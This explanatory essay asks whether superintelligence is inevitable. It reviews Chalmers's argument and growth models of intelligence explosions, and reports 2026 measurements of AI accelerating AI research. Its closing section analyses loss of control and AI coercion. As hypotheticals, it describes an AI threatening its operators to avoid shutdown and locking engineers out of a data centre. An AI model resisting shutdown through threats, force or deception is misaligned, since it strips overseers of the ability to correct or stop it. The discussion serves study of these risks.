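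A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, offered a parody that shows how the thesis could fail. If we taught someone to teach better than any existing teacher, that superteacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers found the parody instructive. A teacher who is 10% better probably can't make their pupils 10% better at teaching, and at some point the limits of the pupils' brains will get in the way. Unlike a teacher, an AI designer can give its successor a different and larger brain, but that alone doesn't guarantee a proportionate improvement.

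Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious objection of this kind. He imagined a 10% increase in intelligence that makes possible only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. After three generations, intelligence would be 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 ≈ 1.18 times its starting level, and even infinitely many generations would raise it to only about 1.21 times that level. If the series began with an AI slightly more intelligent than any human, its descendants would be at most about a fifth more intelligent than that first AI, which would be impressive but far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

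However, diminishing returns don't always impose a limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that gains can get smaller every time and still add up without bound, as long as they don't shrink too quickly. Gains in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink slowly enough. If the increases in Chalmers's example were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but doubling it would take more than 600 generations.

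McDermott had made the same mathematical point in the symposium, that intelligence approaches a limit if its increases shrink exponentially. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because every step has to be at least δ. This makes the induction valid, but one can still doubt that each AI can create a successor that much better than itself. Chalmers acknowledged this, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a full singularity might largely depend on it. According to Awret, though, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander had argued that increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design capacity.

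Thorstad thinks research will yield diminishing returns because good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI systems doing research would face it too. He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in computers' chess ratings.

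The evidence from chess is weaker than it looks. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player will beat another. Chess computers have therefore improved linearly in rating but exponentially in the basic measure. The choice of scale also matters for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which may be true on one scale and false on another, because a 10% increase on one may not be a 10% increase on the other. Chalmers conceded this and restricted his argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. But our intuitions may not be precise enough to settle whether one AI is 10% or 5% more intelligent than another. The evidence about drugs avoids this problem because it only involves counting drugs and dollars.

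Even if machine intelligence levelled off not far above the human level, speed and numbers might partly compensate. Chalmers imagined a being that achieves in a second as much as the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. He thought it would be as far above people as people are above dogs, if not mice. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) also relies on numbers in replying to recent critics. It assumes that AI research effort grows roughly in line with the computing power available to run AI researchers. When one of its authors presented the paper on an online forum, a reader objected that copies of one AI, unlike newly hired researchers, bring no new ideas or training. The author answered that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and have new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader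 granted that a few copies might add output roughly in proportion to their number, but thought that a company staffed entirely by copies would share all the engineer's blind spots. That worry grows with the number of copies, and an intelligence explosion would presumably involve very many.

### The argument without "intelligence"

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured in both people and machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument in terms of two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of G is better, in at least the same proportion, at creating systems with G. People must also be able to create a system with more of G than they have. H is a capacity we care about, and a large enough increase in G must always bring some increase in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

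More formally, let G(x) be the amount of G in a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x could create. People can create a system AI₁ with more of G than they have. Let δ now be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(people), which is greater than 1. Because G is self-amplifying, G′(AI₁) is at least δ times G′(people), and G′(people) is at least G(AI₁), since people created AI₁. So AI₁ can create a system with at least δ times its own G. Repeating this n times gives at least δⁿ times the human level, which grows without limit, and H rises with it. If δ is 1.1 and a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, the process takes 73 generations.

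This version no longer requires a general measure of intelligence, but it still depends on the proportionality thesis, which is now part of the definition of a self-amplifying capacity. The blog post *The Singularity, Again* reports Block's suggestion that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. Chalmers's restatement only requires one of the tricks to be self-amplifying, but an explosion in that ability need not spread to the others. If it doesn't, the result might be a superhuman programmer that is no better than people at most other things.

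Ord gives a current reason to take this worry seriously. Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a system trains on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically. Performance might level off where no such check exists. Programming is fairly easy to check and wisdom isn't, so an explosion in programming ability might do little to increase wisdom. Chalmers replied to an earlier form of this worry that G need only correlate with the ability to create systems that have H. A brilliant programmer without much wisdom might still be able to build something wise. That seems possible, but the programmer would need some way to tell whether it had succeeded.

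### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers described three kinds of obstacle to a singularity. A structural obstacle is the lack of any suitable self-amplifying capacity. People might be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish too quickly. A correlation obstacle arises when some capacity grows explosively but little else of interest grows with it. A manifestation obstacle arises when people or machines have the capacity to create better systems but don't use it. Chalmers called anything that prevents them from using it a defeater.

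Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of energy or something else, but Chalmers thought foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI. He noted that situational defeaters are not sharply separate from a lack of capacity, since it is hard to say whether people without enough energy to build an AI lack the capacity or have it but can't use it.

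Motivational defeaters arise when those who could build more capable AI don't want to, or when someone actively prevents them. Most people might turn against building human-level AI as it gets closer, and governments might use legal, financial or military means to prevent it. AI systems might also decline to create their successors, like the selfish machine that worried Good in 1962, either because people designed them that way or because they saw that creating successors was not in their interests.

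Chalmers considered manifestation obstacles the most serious of the three kinds and motivational defeaters the most likely defeaters, though he thought it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters. Awret reports that the commentators disagreed about this too. McDermott and the writer Pamela McCorduck thought structural obstacles more likely, while the AI researcher Murray Shanahan discussed ways motivation might fail.

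### The missing premise

The argument supports the conclusion that superintelligence will come within centuries unless something stops it, which Chalmers calls a defeater. Removing that condition requires the further premise that no defeater will occur. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested in the symposium that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe people out first, Chalmers replied, "Perhaps so, perhaps not." He was content to conclude that there will be a singularity if there are no defeaters.

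The singularity is inevitable only if no defeater would occur whatever people chose, so it is not enough to claim that none will occur. That stronger claim is hard to defend for humanity as a whole, because a decision by everyone not to build superintelligence would be a motivational defeater.

A fifty-year ban would defeat a forecast of superintelligence by 2040, but it might not affect Chalmers's conclusion, which allows several centuries. Over that long a period, a defeater has to be permanent or repeated. Chalmers doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely, and cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him that the American government would not even try. He also thought that if the first AI above the human level greatly valued creating more intelligent successors, a singularity might well be inevitable from then on.

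One contributor, Ben Goertzel, proposed building a defeater called an "AI Nanny", slightly more intelligent than people, which would monitor the world and prevent anyone from building more advanced AI until people understood the risks better. Chalmers worried that such a system would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so somebody would probably have a more intelligent AI by the time the Nanny was ready. He allowed that a huge worldwide project might avoid this problem, but doubted that such a project was feasible. Elsewhere in his reply he wrote that it is "probably inevitable" that someone will eventually build an AI above the human level and leave it unconfined. His three premises do not support this judgement about how people will behave.

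Two other contributors thought that superintelligence would come anyway. The economist Robin Hanson argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to it without AI. Chalmers answered that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years, and he saw little reason to expect culture to produce superintelligence within centuries either. The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that the laws of physics make the singularity inevitable. He held that the universe must end in a collapse that only intelligent beings could steer, and that no carbon-based life could survive long enough to do it. Chalmers did not feel qualified to judge the physics, but he pointed out that an AI no more intelligent than people might be able to steer the collapse. Even if Tipler is right, the singularity only has to happen before the universe ends,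 so it need not happen in the next billion years.

Being confident in each premise is also not enough to conclude that superintelligence is inevitable. Someone who gives each of the three premises a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give superintelligence only about a 73% chance, even if there are no defeaters.

### What recent progress has changed

Chalmers's premise about human-level AI is much easier to accept in 2026 than it was in 2010, when he believed that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Since then, AI has supplied core insights into longstanding mathematical problems, as Clark told the IMF. According to Ord, the length of the computer tasks that AI can complete has also grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. Human-level AI within centuries now looks like a cautious forecast, and defending it no longer requires an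 appeal to brain emulation. Ord warns, however, that a system could complete every task in the tests used to measure this growth and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

The extension premise has gained even more support. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, one of the methods Chalmers thought extendible, and companies have kept extending it with more data, more computing power and better algorithms. If extending machine learning produces human-level AI, it would be strange if the method stopped working at exactly that point.

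The evidence for the amplification premise is mixed. Ord reports that AI has already found better algorithms for training neural networks, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents evidence that automated research could overcome diminishing returns. These findings make it harder to maintain that machines cannot help design better machines. But the proportionality thesis concerns how much they help and for how long. AI systems could do most of the work of building their successors while each generation improved by less than the one before.

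## Whether AI that improves AI must produce runaway growth

As AI systems take over the work of building their successors, better systems do more research, but discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. Economists weigh these opposing effects with an equation that is the starting point for most recent mathematical work on intelligence explosions.

### The standard model

Let A be the capability of the best AI systems and t be time. The standard model assumes that the speed at which A grows depends only on how large A already is:

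dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly each improvement helps with the next. If A doubles, its speed of growth is multiplied by 2^r, so the speed doubles when r is 1 and more than doubles when r is larger.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r and integrate over time. Unless r is exactly 1, this gives

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt

where A₀ is the starting level. If r is below 1, A grows more slowly than an exponential. If r is exactly 1, the solution is ordinary exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt). If r is above 1, then 1 − r is negative and the right-hand side shrinks, reaching zero at a definite time. The left-hand side is then a negative power of A, which can only approach zero if A goes to infinity. The curve has a vertical asymptote at

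t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

With k and A₀ both set to 1, the three regimes look like this:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | asymptote |

The fastest curve has only quadrupled halfway to its asymptote, so somebody watching it then would have little reason to expect the runaway growth that follows.

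Even the slowest curve, with r = 0.5, never stops rising. A reaches 100 times its starting level at t = 18 and a million times at about t = 2,000, whereas exponential growth reaches a million times before t = 14. The model has no ceiling, so A eventually passes any level whatever the value of r. Nobody can use it to show that superintelligence must come eventually, because endless growth is one of the model's assumptions.

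Human population growth shows the risk of extrapolating such curves. According to Ord, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2, a curve with an asymptote. But the growth rate has fallen since the 1960s, mainly because people had fewer children and not because they ran out of food.

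### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is positive, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, the percentage growth that a fixed group of researchers can achieve falls by about a quarter each time technology doubles.

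With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the number of researchers. With the values above, increasing the number of researchers by 2% a year would sustain 3% annual growth in technology, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3.

AI changes this because better technology can directly supply more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A now measure how efficiently they use computing power. A company that doubles A can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If C is the computing power it uses to run them, then L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

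dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the standard model with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth has an asymptote if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2. Swapping the two values gives an r of 0.8.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. With r = 0.8, each takes about 15% longer than the one before. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take 5.8 years with r = 1.2 and ten years with exponential growth. With r = 0.8, which economists would describe as diminishing returns, the same improvement still takes only about 20 years.

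Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find amounts to saying that β is large. The falling number of new drugs per research dollar supports him in medicine, but β can differ between fields, and software doesn't need clinical trials. In their Forethought report on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in effect argue that λ could be greater than β in AI software. Davidson and three economists developed the idea further in 2026, in a model where AI does research and development as well as people do.

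Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion of labour, in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would where that was more effective. But the singularity ends in superintelligence, and the model's equation doesn't describe how a billion human-level researchers would create it. Although they might well find a way, anyone who uses the model to predict the singularity needs to explain how they would do so.

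### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need to run experiments, which Jones's equation leaves out. Suppose research output depends on the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments, each with an exponent of one half. If computing power is fixed, doubling the number of researchers helps only as much as increasing both by 40%. The effective value of λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and r falls from 1.2 to 0.9. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, extra researchers add nothing and r is only 0.6.

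More efficient software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling of A halves that requirement, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and r returns to 1.2. But this works only if small experiments are good enough. If researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and the best ones keep growing, more efficient software may not allow any more experiments.

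Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that research progress depends less on rare insights than on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run. Anthropic uses this to argue that AI can automate much of the work. The same view is also a reason to think that computing power would limit progress once AI had automated the work. Anthropic lists chips, electricity and bandwidth among the constraints that might stall progress, but considers a stall unlikely.

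Estimates differ on how much faster labour speeds up progress when computing power stays the same. Anthropic's employees estimated that the AI model Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive. The company then estimated that this gain would have to be roughly ten times as large to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up labour fivefold would be enough.

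If progress is proportional to labour raised to some power, Redwood Research's guess of a fivefold speed-up implies an exponent of about 0.43, and Anthropic's estimate of a fortyfold speed-up implies about 0.19. If λ took these values and β were 0.4, r would be 1.03 on Redwood's guess and 0.79 on Anthropic's estimate, on opposite sides of the threshold. The comparison is rough, because speeding up one researcher helps more than adding a second who may duplicate the work, but people who know the industry well still disagree by enough to change the answer.

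### Faster than exponential, but finite on every date

The standard model makes growth look more explosive than it need be, because it jumps straight from exponential growth to growth with an asymptote. Ord replaces kA^r with any function f(A) that stays positive. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time to climb from the starting level to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

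There is an asymptote if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. Growth can outpace every exponential and still fail the condition. For example, if f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, and A grows as a double exponential, A₀^(e^t). Starting from 2, A would be about 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3, but finite at every time.

This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, preferred this equation to those with an asymptote because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He therefore doubted that there would be a singularity in the mathematical sense.

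Only a narrow range of functions grow faster than exponentially without reaching an asymptote. Ord would have treated this range as a footnote if the equations had not assumed that improvement is continuous, with each tiny gain immediately speeding up the next. Real improvements come in steps because a company has to design and train a model, which can take months, before that model can help with its successor.

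Suppose A increases by A² in each generation. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. If each generation takes a year, A is still finite in every year, because finitely many steps of finite size cannot add up to infinity, however steep the rule is. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

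An asymptote is possible only if the steps themselves get shorter. Ord calls the time one round takes the generation time and proves that A has an asymptote exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- A passes every level if there are enough rounds.

Both conditions are necessary. If only finitely many rounds fit before a given date, A is still finite on that date, and if A never passes some limit, more rounds won't take it past that limit. Together they are sufficient, because all the rounds finish by a certain date, and A has passed every level by then.

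In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. Suppose AI systems do the research needed to double the speed of computers. Each doubling lets the AI researchers run twice as fast, which halves the time needed for the next. If the first takes two years, the whole infinite series of doublings takes 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years, after which computers are infinitely fast. The gains can even shrink from one round to the next, as long as they still add up without limit.

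Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades to design, and a better way of training models from scratch takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but if the model stays the same, the benefits probably run out soon. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that shorten their own training and also expected the generation time to reach a minimum.

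A minimum doubling time would rule out an asymptote but still allow an intelligence explosion. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than three months. After three years and nine months, computers would be 16 times as fast as at the start, and they would then get 16 times faster every year. Ord adds that speeding up human research tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress every year. The singularity therefore doesn't require an asymptote or, strictly, even faster-than-exponential growth.

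### Physical ceilings

Growth could also stop before it produced a superintelligence. Ord lists several possible ceilings. Some are far away, such as the energy available from our solar system's one star and the need, even for a perfect reasoner, to run experiments to learn about the world. Among the nearer ones, silicon chips and neural networks may each have a best possible version that is well below what physics allows, and the available training data leaves out much of what people know but never write down. An explosion might therefore end at different levels depending on where it started.

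Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, translated some of these ceilings into limits on the growth equation. Electrical power, cooling and the speed at which chips exchange data restrict how fast a system can improve. One limit comes from thermodynamics, because erasing a bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of energy.

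These limits are good reasons not to expect infinite capability, but they give little reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Today's chips are probably much less efficient at thinking than brains, but the brain shows that physics permits human-level intelligence on very little power. The physical maximum is unlikely to be only just above the human level. Shortages of chips and power stations are more likely to matter in the next few years, but they slow companies' expansion without limiting its eventual size.

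Jafari and colleagues also propose a test in which companies log their systems' capabilities over time and estimate r from how the speed of growth changes as capability rises. An asymptote is impossible if r is at most 1 and the constant in front of the equation stays bounded, but inevitable if r stays above 1.

Ord disagrees about how much such a test could show. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole future course of f(A), and companies can measure only the part they have already covered. The value of r could fall from 1.5 as the system approaches a ceiling, or rise from 0.8 after a new discovery. Ord accepts measured values as evidence, but thinks they can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. Rising growth rates aren't a sure sign of an asymptote either. If capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in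 the third and so on, it would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and still finite on every later date.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is either 0.55 or 0.65, so that r is either 1.05 or 0.95. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 8.6 years when r is 1.05 and 11.7 years when it is 0.95. The first curve reaches infinity after about 29 years and the second never does, but noisy data would make them hard to tell apart for most of a decade.

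### How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside a company. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

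Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, examined what the eightfold figure implies for the speed of research. If other work is a strict bottleneck, someone who spends half their time coding can at best double their output, even if coding becomes instant. An eightfold rise suggests either that other work isn't a strict bottleneck or that much of the extra code is for things nobody would have bothered with before. A reader of Kwa's analysis described something like the second possibility, saying they could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

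Staff surveys also have problems. The fourfold gain in productivity is the median answer from 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence about risk, because of its small sample and its wording, and because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

Controlled tests give clearer results on narrower questions. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI and asks the model to make it run faster. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. In another experiment, AI agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the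 gap between the worst and the best possible result, using about $18,000 of computing, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

The hardest part of AI research to automate may be deciding which problems to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared each model's suggestions with the researchers'. It preferred those of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had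 done badly.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much AI research and development is done by AI. Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Claude leads a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. People and Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work, meaning Claude did large parts of it under close direction.

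Claude's 26% share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude did that share instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend much of the time they save checking Claude's work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence about speed. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they were confident that faster growth in training compute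 did not explain the speedup. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval: 1.5–2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

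Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic may have understated the acceleration in public. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version of the same document that the true figure might exceed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

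Progress has sped up this much before without AI doing the research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Claude was writing hardly any of Anthropic's code then. METR's comparison period begins at almost the same time, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. But a better training method can evidently roughly double the pace by itself, and METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025.

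Even if AI caused most of the recent acceleration, that doesn't show that r is above 1. While AI is taking over work from people, progress speeds up whatever the value of r, because the company is adding a lot of new labour. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth for this reason, as generation times fall from human to machine timescales. Once AI does nearly all the work, the pace depends mainly on whether better AI speeds up research more than harder problems slow it down. The 2026 measurements come from the period when AI is still taking over the work, while the disagreement about runaway growth is about what happens afterwards.

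### Forecasts, and better ways to measure

Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Those figures cover only six months, and the last tasks to automate may be much harder than the first. But sceptical forecasts have recently done badly. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz says that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

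Another common extrapolation uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Anthropic says that this length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven previously. Its own examples don't clearly show this acceleration. Claude models managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. The first increase is about 22-fold and the second eightfold, which would suggest a slowdown, but three models are too few to support either trend.

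Task length is also a poor guide to an asymptote because, as Ord points out, it would go to infinity if a machine merely became perfectly reliable at the tasks in the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR could say only that Mythos Preview handled tasks of at least 16 hours, because METR had few longer tasks to test the model on.

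AI companies have begun to publish a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before further training. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses many of the gains that come from teaching models to program and solve scientific problems. Loss also has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and a model close to that floor might still improve a great deal with further training.

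Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, meaning the time between one model and the successor it helped to build. These would be easier to interpret than most scores because they don't depend on how intelligence is measured. A fall from twelve months to six and then to three would be a better warning of runaway growth than a higher benchmark score.

### What follows about inevitability

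All these equations describe what happens if the process continues, and they hold the behavior of the people who run it constant. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, C is computing power that people must buy and supply with electricity, and δ depends on people wanting the research done. No value of r can show that people will keep supplying the computing power or wanting the research.

The value of r does affect what their choices can achieve. Suppose that λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the asymptote is 7.7 years away. Permanently cutting the computing power for AI researchers by 90% would make progress about four times slower and move the asymptote to about 31 years away, but would not remove it. To remove the asymptote, people would have to change the form of the equation, for example with the caps on power or the tests before each new stage of growth that Jafari and colleagues propose. A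 minimum interval between generations would also be enough, by Ord's theorem, although A could still grow enormously in each generation.

A high r also makes waiting more dangerous. In the case with r = 1.5, capability takes half the available time to quadruple, then grows a hundredfold in the next 45% of that time. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence might have very little time left to respond. If r is below 1, it has longer, but superintelligence may still arrive unless progress meets a ceiling or somebody stops it.

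Anthropic drew a similar distinction in June, when it wrote that an AI able to design its own successor without human help is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. That is still a reasonable reading of the evidence. The acceleration makes early superintelligence more likely if AI companies carry on, but it leaves open whether anyone could get them to stop.

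## How human choice, AI coercion and gradual integration differ

Whether anyone could get AI companies to stop depends partly on what keeps the process going. If people are choosing to build superintelligence, they would have to change their minds or agree on limits. If an AI is forcing them to go on, they would have to defeat it. If the process is many small steps that each make sense, somebody would have to notice where the steps lead. We can tell these routes apart by asking who decides, whether the people affected consent, and whether they can undo the step.

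| Route | Who decides? | Do the people affected consent? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice | People who know they are building or adopting ever stronger AI | The builders do, but others may not | Usually, because each new system needs another decision |
| AI coercion | AI systems | No, or only because of threats or deception | Only by overpowering or outwitting the AI |
| Gradual integration | Many people decide on single steps, and nobody decides on the outcome | To their own steps, but not to the total | Early steps easily, later ones at a growing cost |

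AI risk researchers have drawn similar distinctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by whether responsibility lies mainly with people who misuse AI, with AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, or with the interactions of many systems. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) ask whose actions led to a harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Human choice is broader than misuse, since people who knowingly build superintelligence may mean well. Judging whether the singularity is inevitable also requires asking whether anyone can still turn back, which matters less for assigning blame.

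### Undoing a step

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Which of the two applies affects whether the outcome is inevitable. If regaining control is impossible, nobody can change the outcome, but if it is extremely costly, people still can, though they may decide not to.

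Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They rate cases by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The cases range from deviations that people can contain fairly easily to human extinction.

In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Nobody had decided to cause the crash, but people stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell contrast it with a fictional "production web" of fully automated companies that trade mainly with one another. By the time people realise that these companies are working against human interests, they already depend on the companies for basic needs. In the best version of the story, people still manage to shut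 the companies down, but doing so causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

The answer also depends on who tries to turn back. In the same story, a company that insists on keeping its human staff loses out to cheaper, fully automated rivals. A law that applied to every company could have kept people in charge without ruining any one of them.

### Threats, offers and baselines

In everyday speech, "coercion" can refer to advertising, social pressure or the need to earn a living. Most philosophers now use it more narrowly, following a paper that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* condenses his account to six conditions. Applied to an AI that wants to stay switched on, they imply that it coerces its operators if and only if:

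- it aims to keep them from switching it off;
- it communicates a claim to them;
- according to the claim, it will respond to being switched off by doing something that makes this option worse for them than leaving it on;
- they find the claim credible;
- they leave it on;
- they do so partly to make the threatened consequence less likely.

An AI that blacks out a city through a malfunction meets almost none of these conditions. It causes harm, and people may lose control of it, but it isn't trying to get anyone to do anything. If an AI threatens its operators and they switch it off anyway, Nozick would say that it only attempted coercion. Some philosophers disagree because they regard coercion as a technique that may or may not work, but only successful coercion matters for the singularity.

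Nozick's conditions leave out direct force. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisoning someone, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats. An AI that locked engineers out of a data centre would be closer to the physical kind, since it would not need them to decide anything. The route called AI coercion includes both kinds, as well as deception, which philosophers usually discuss separately as a form of manipulation.

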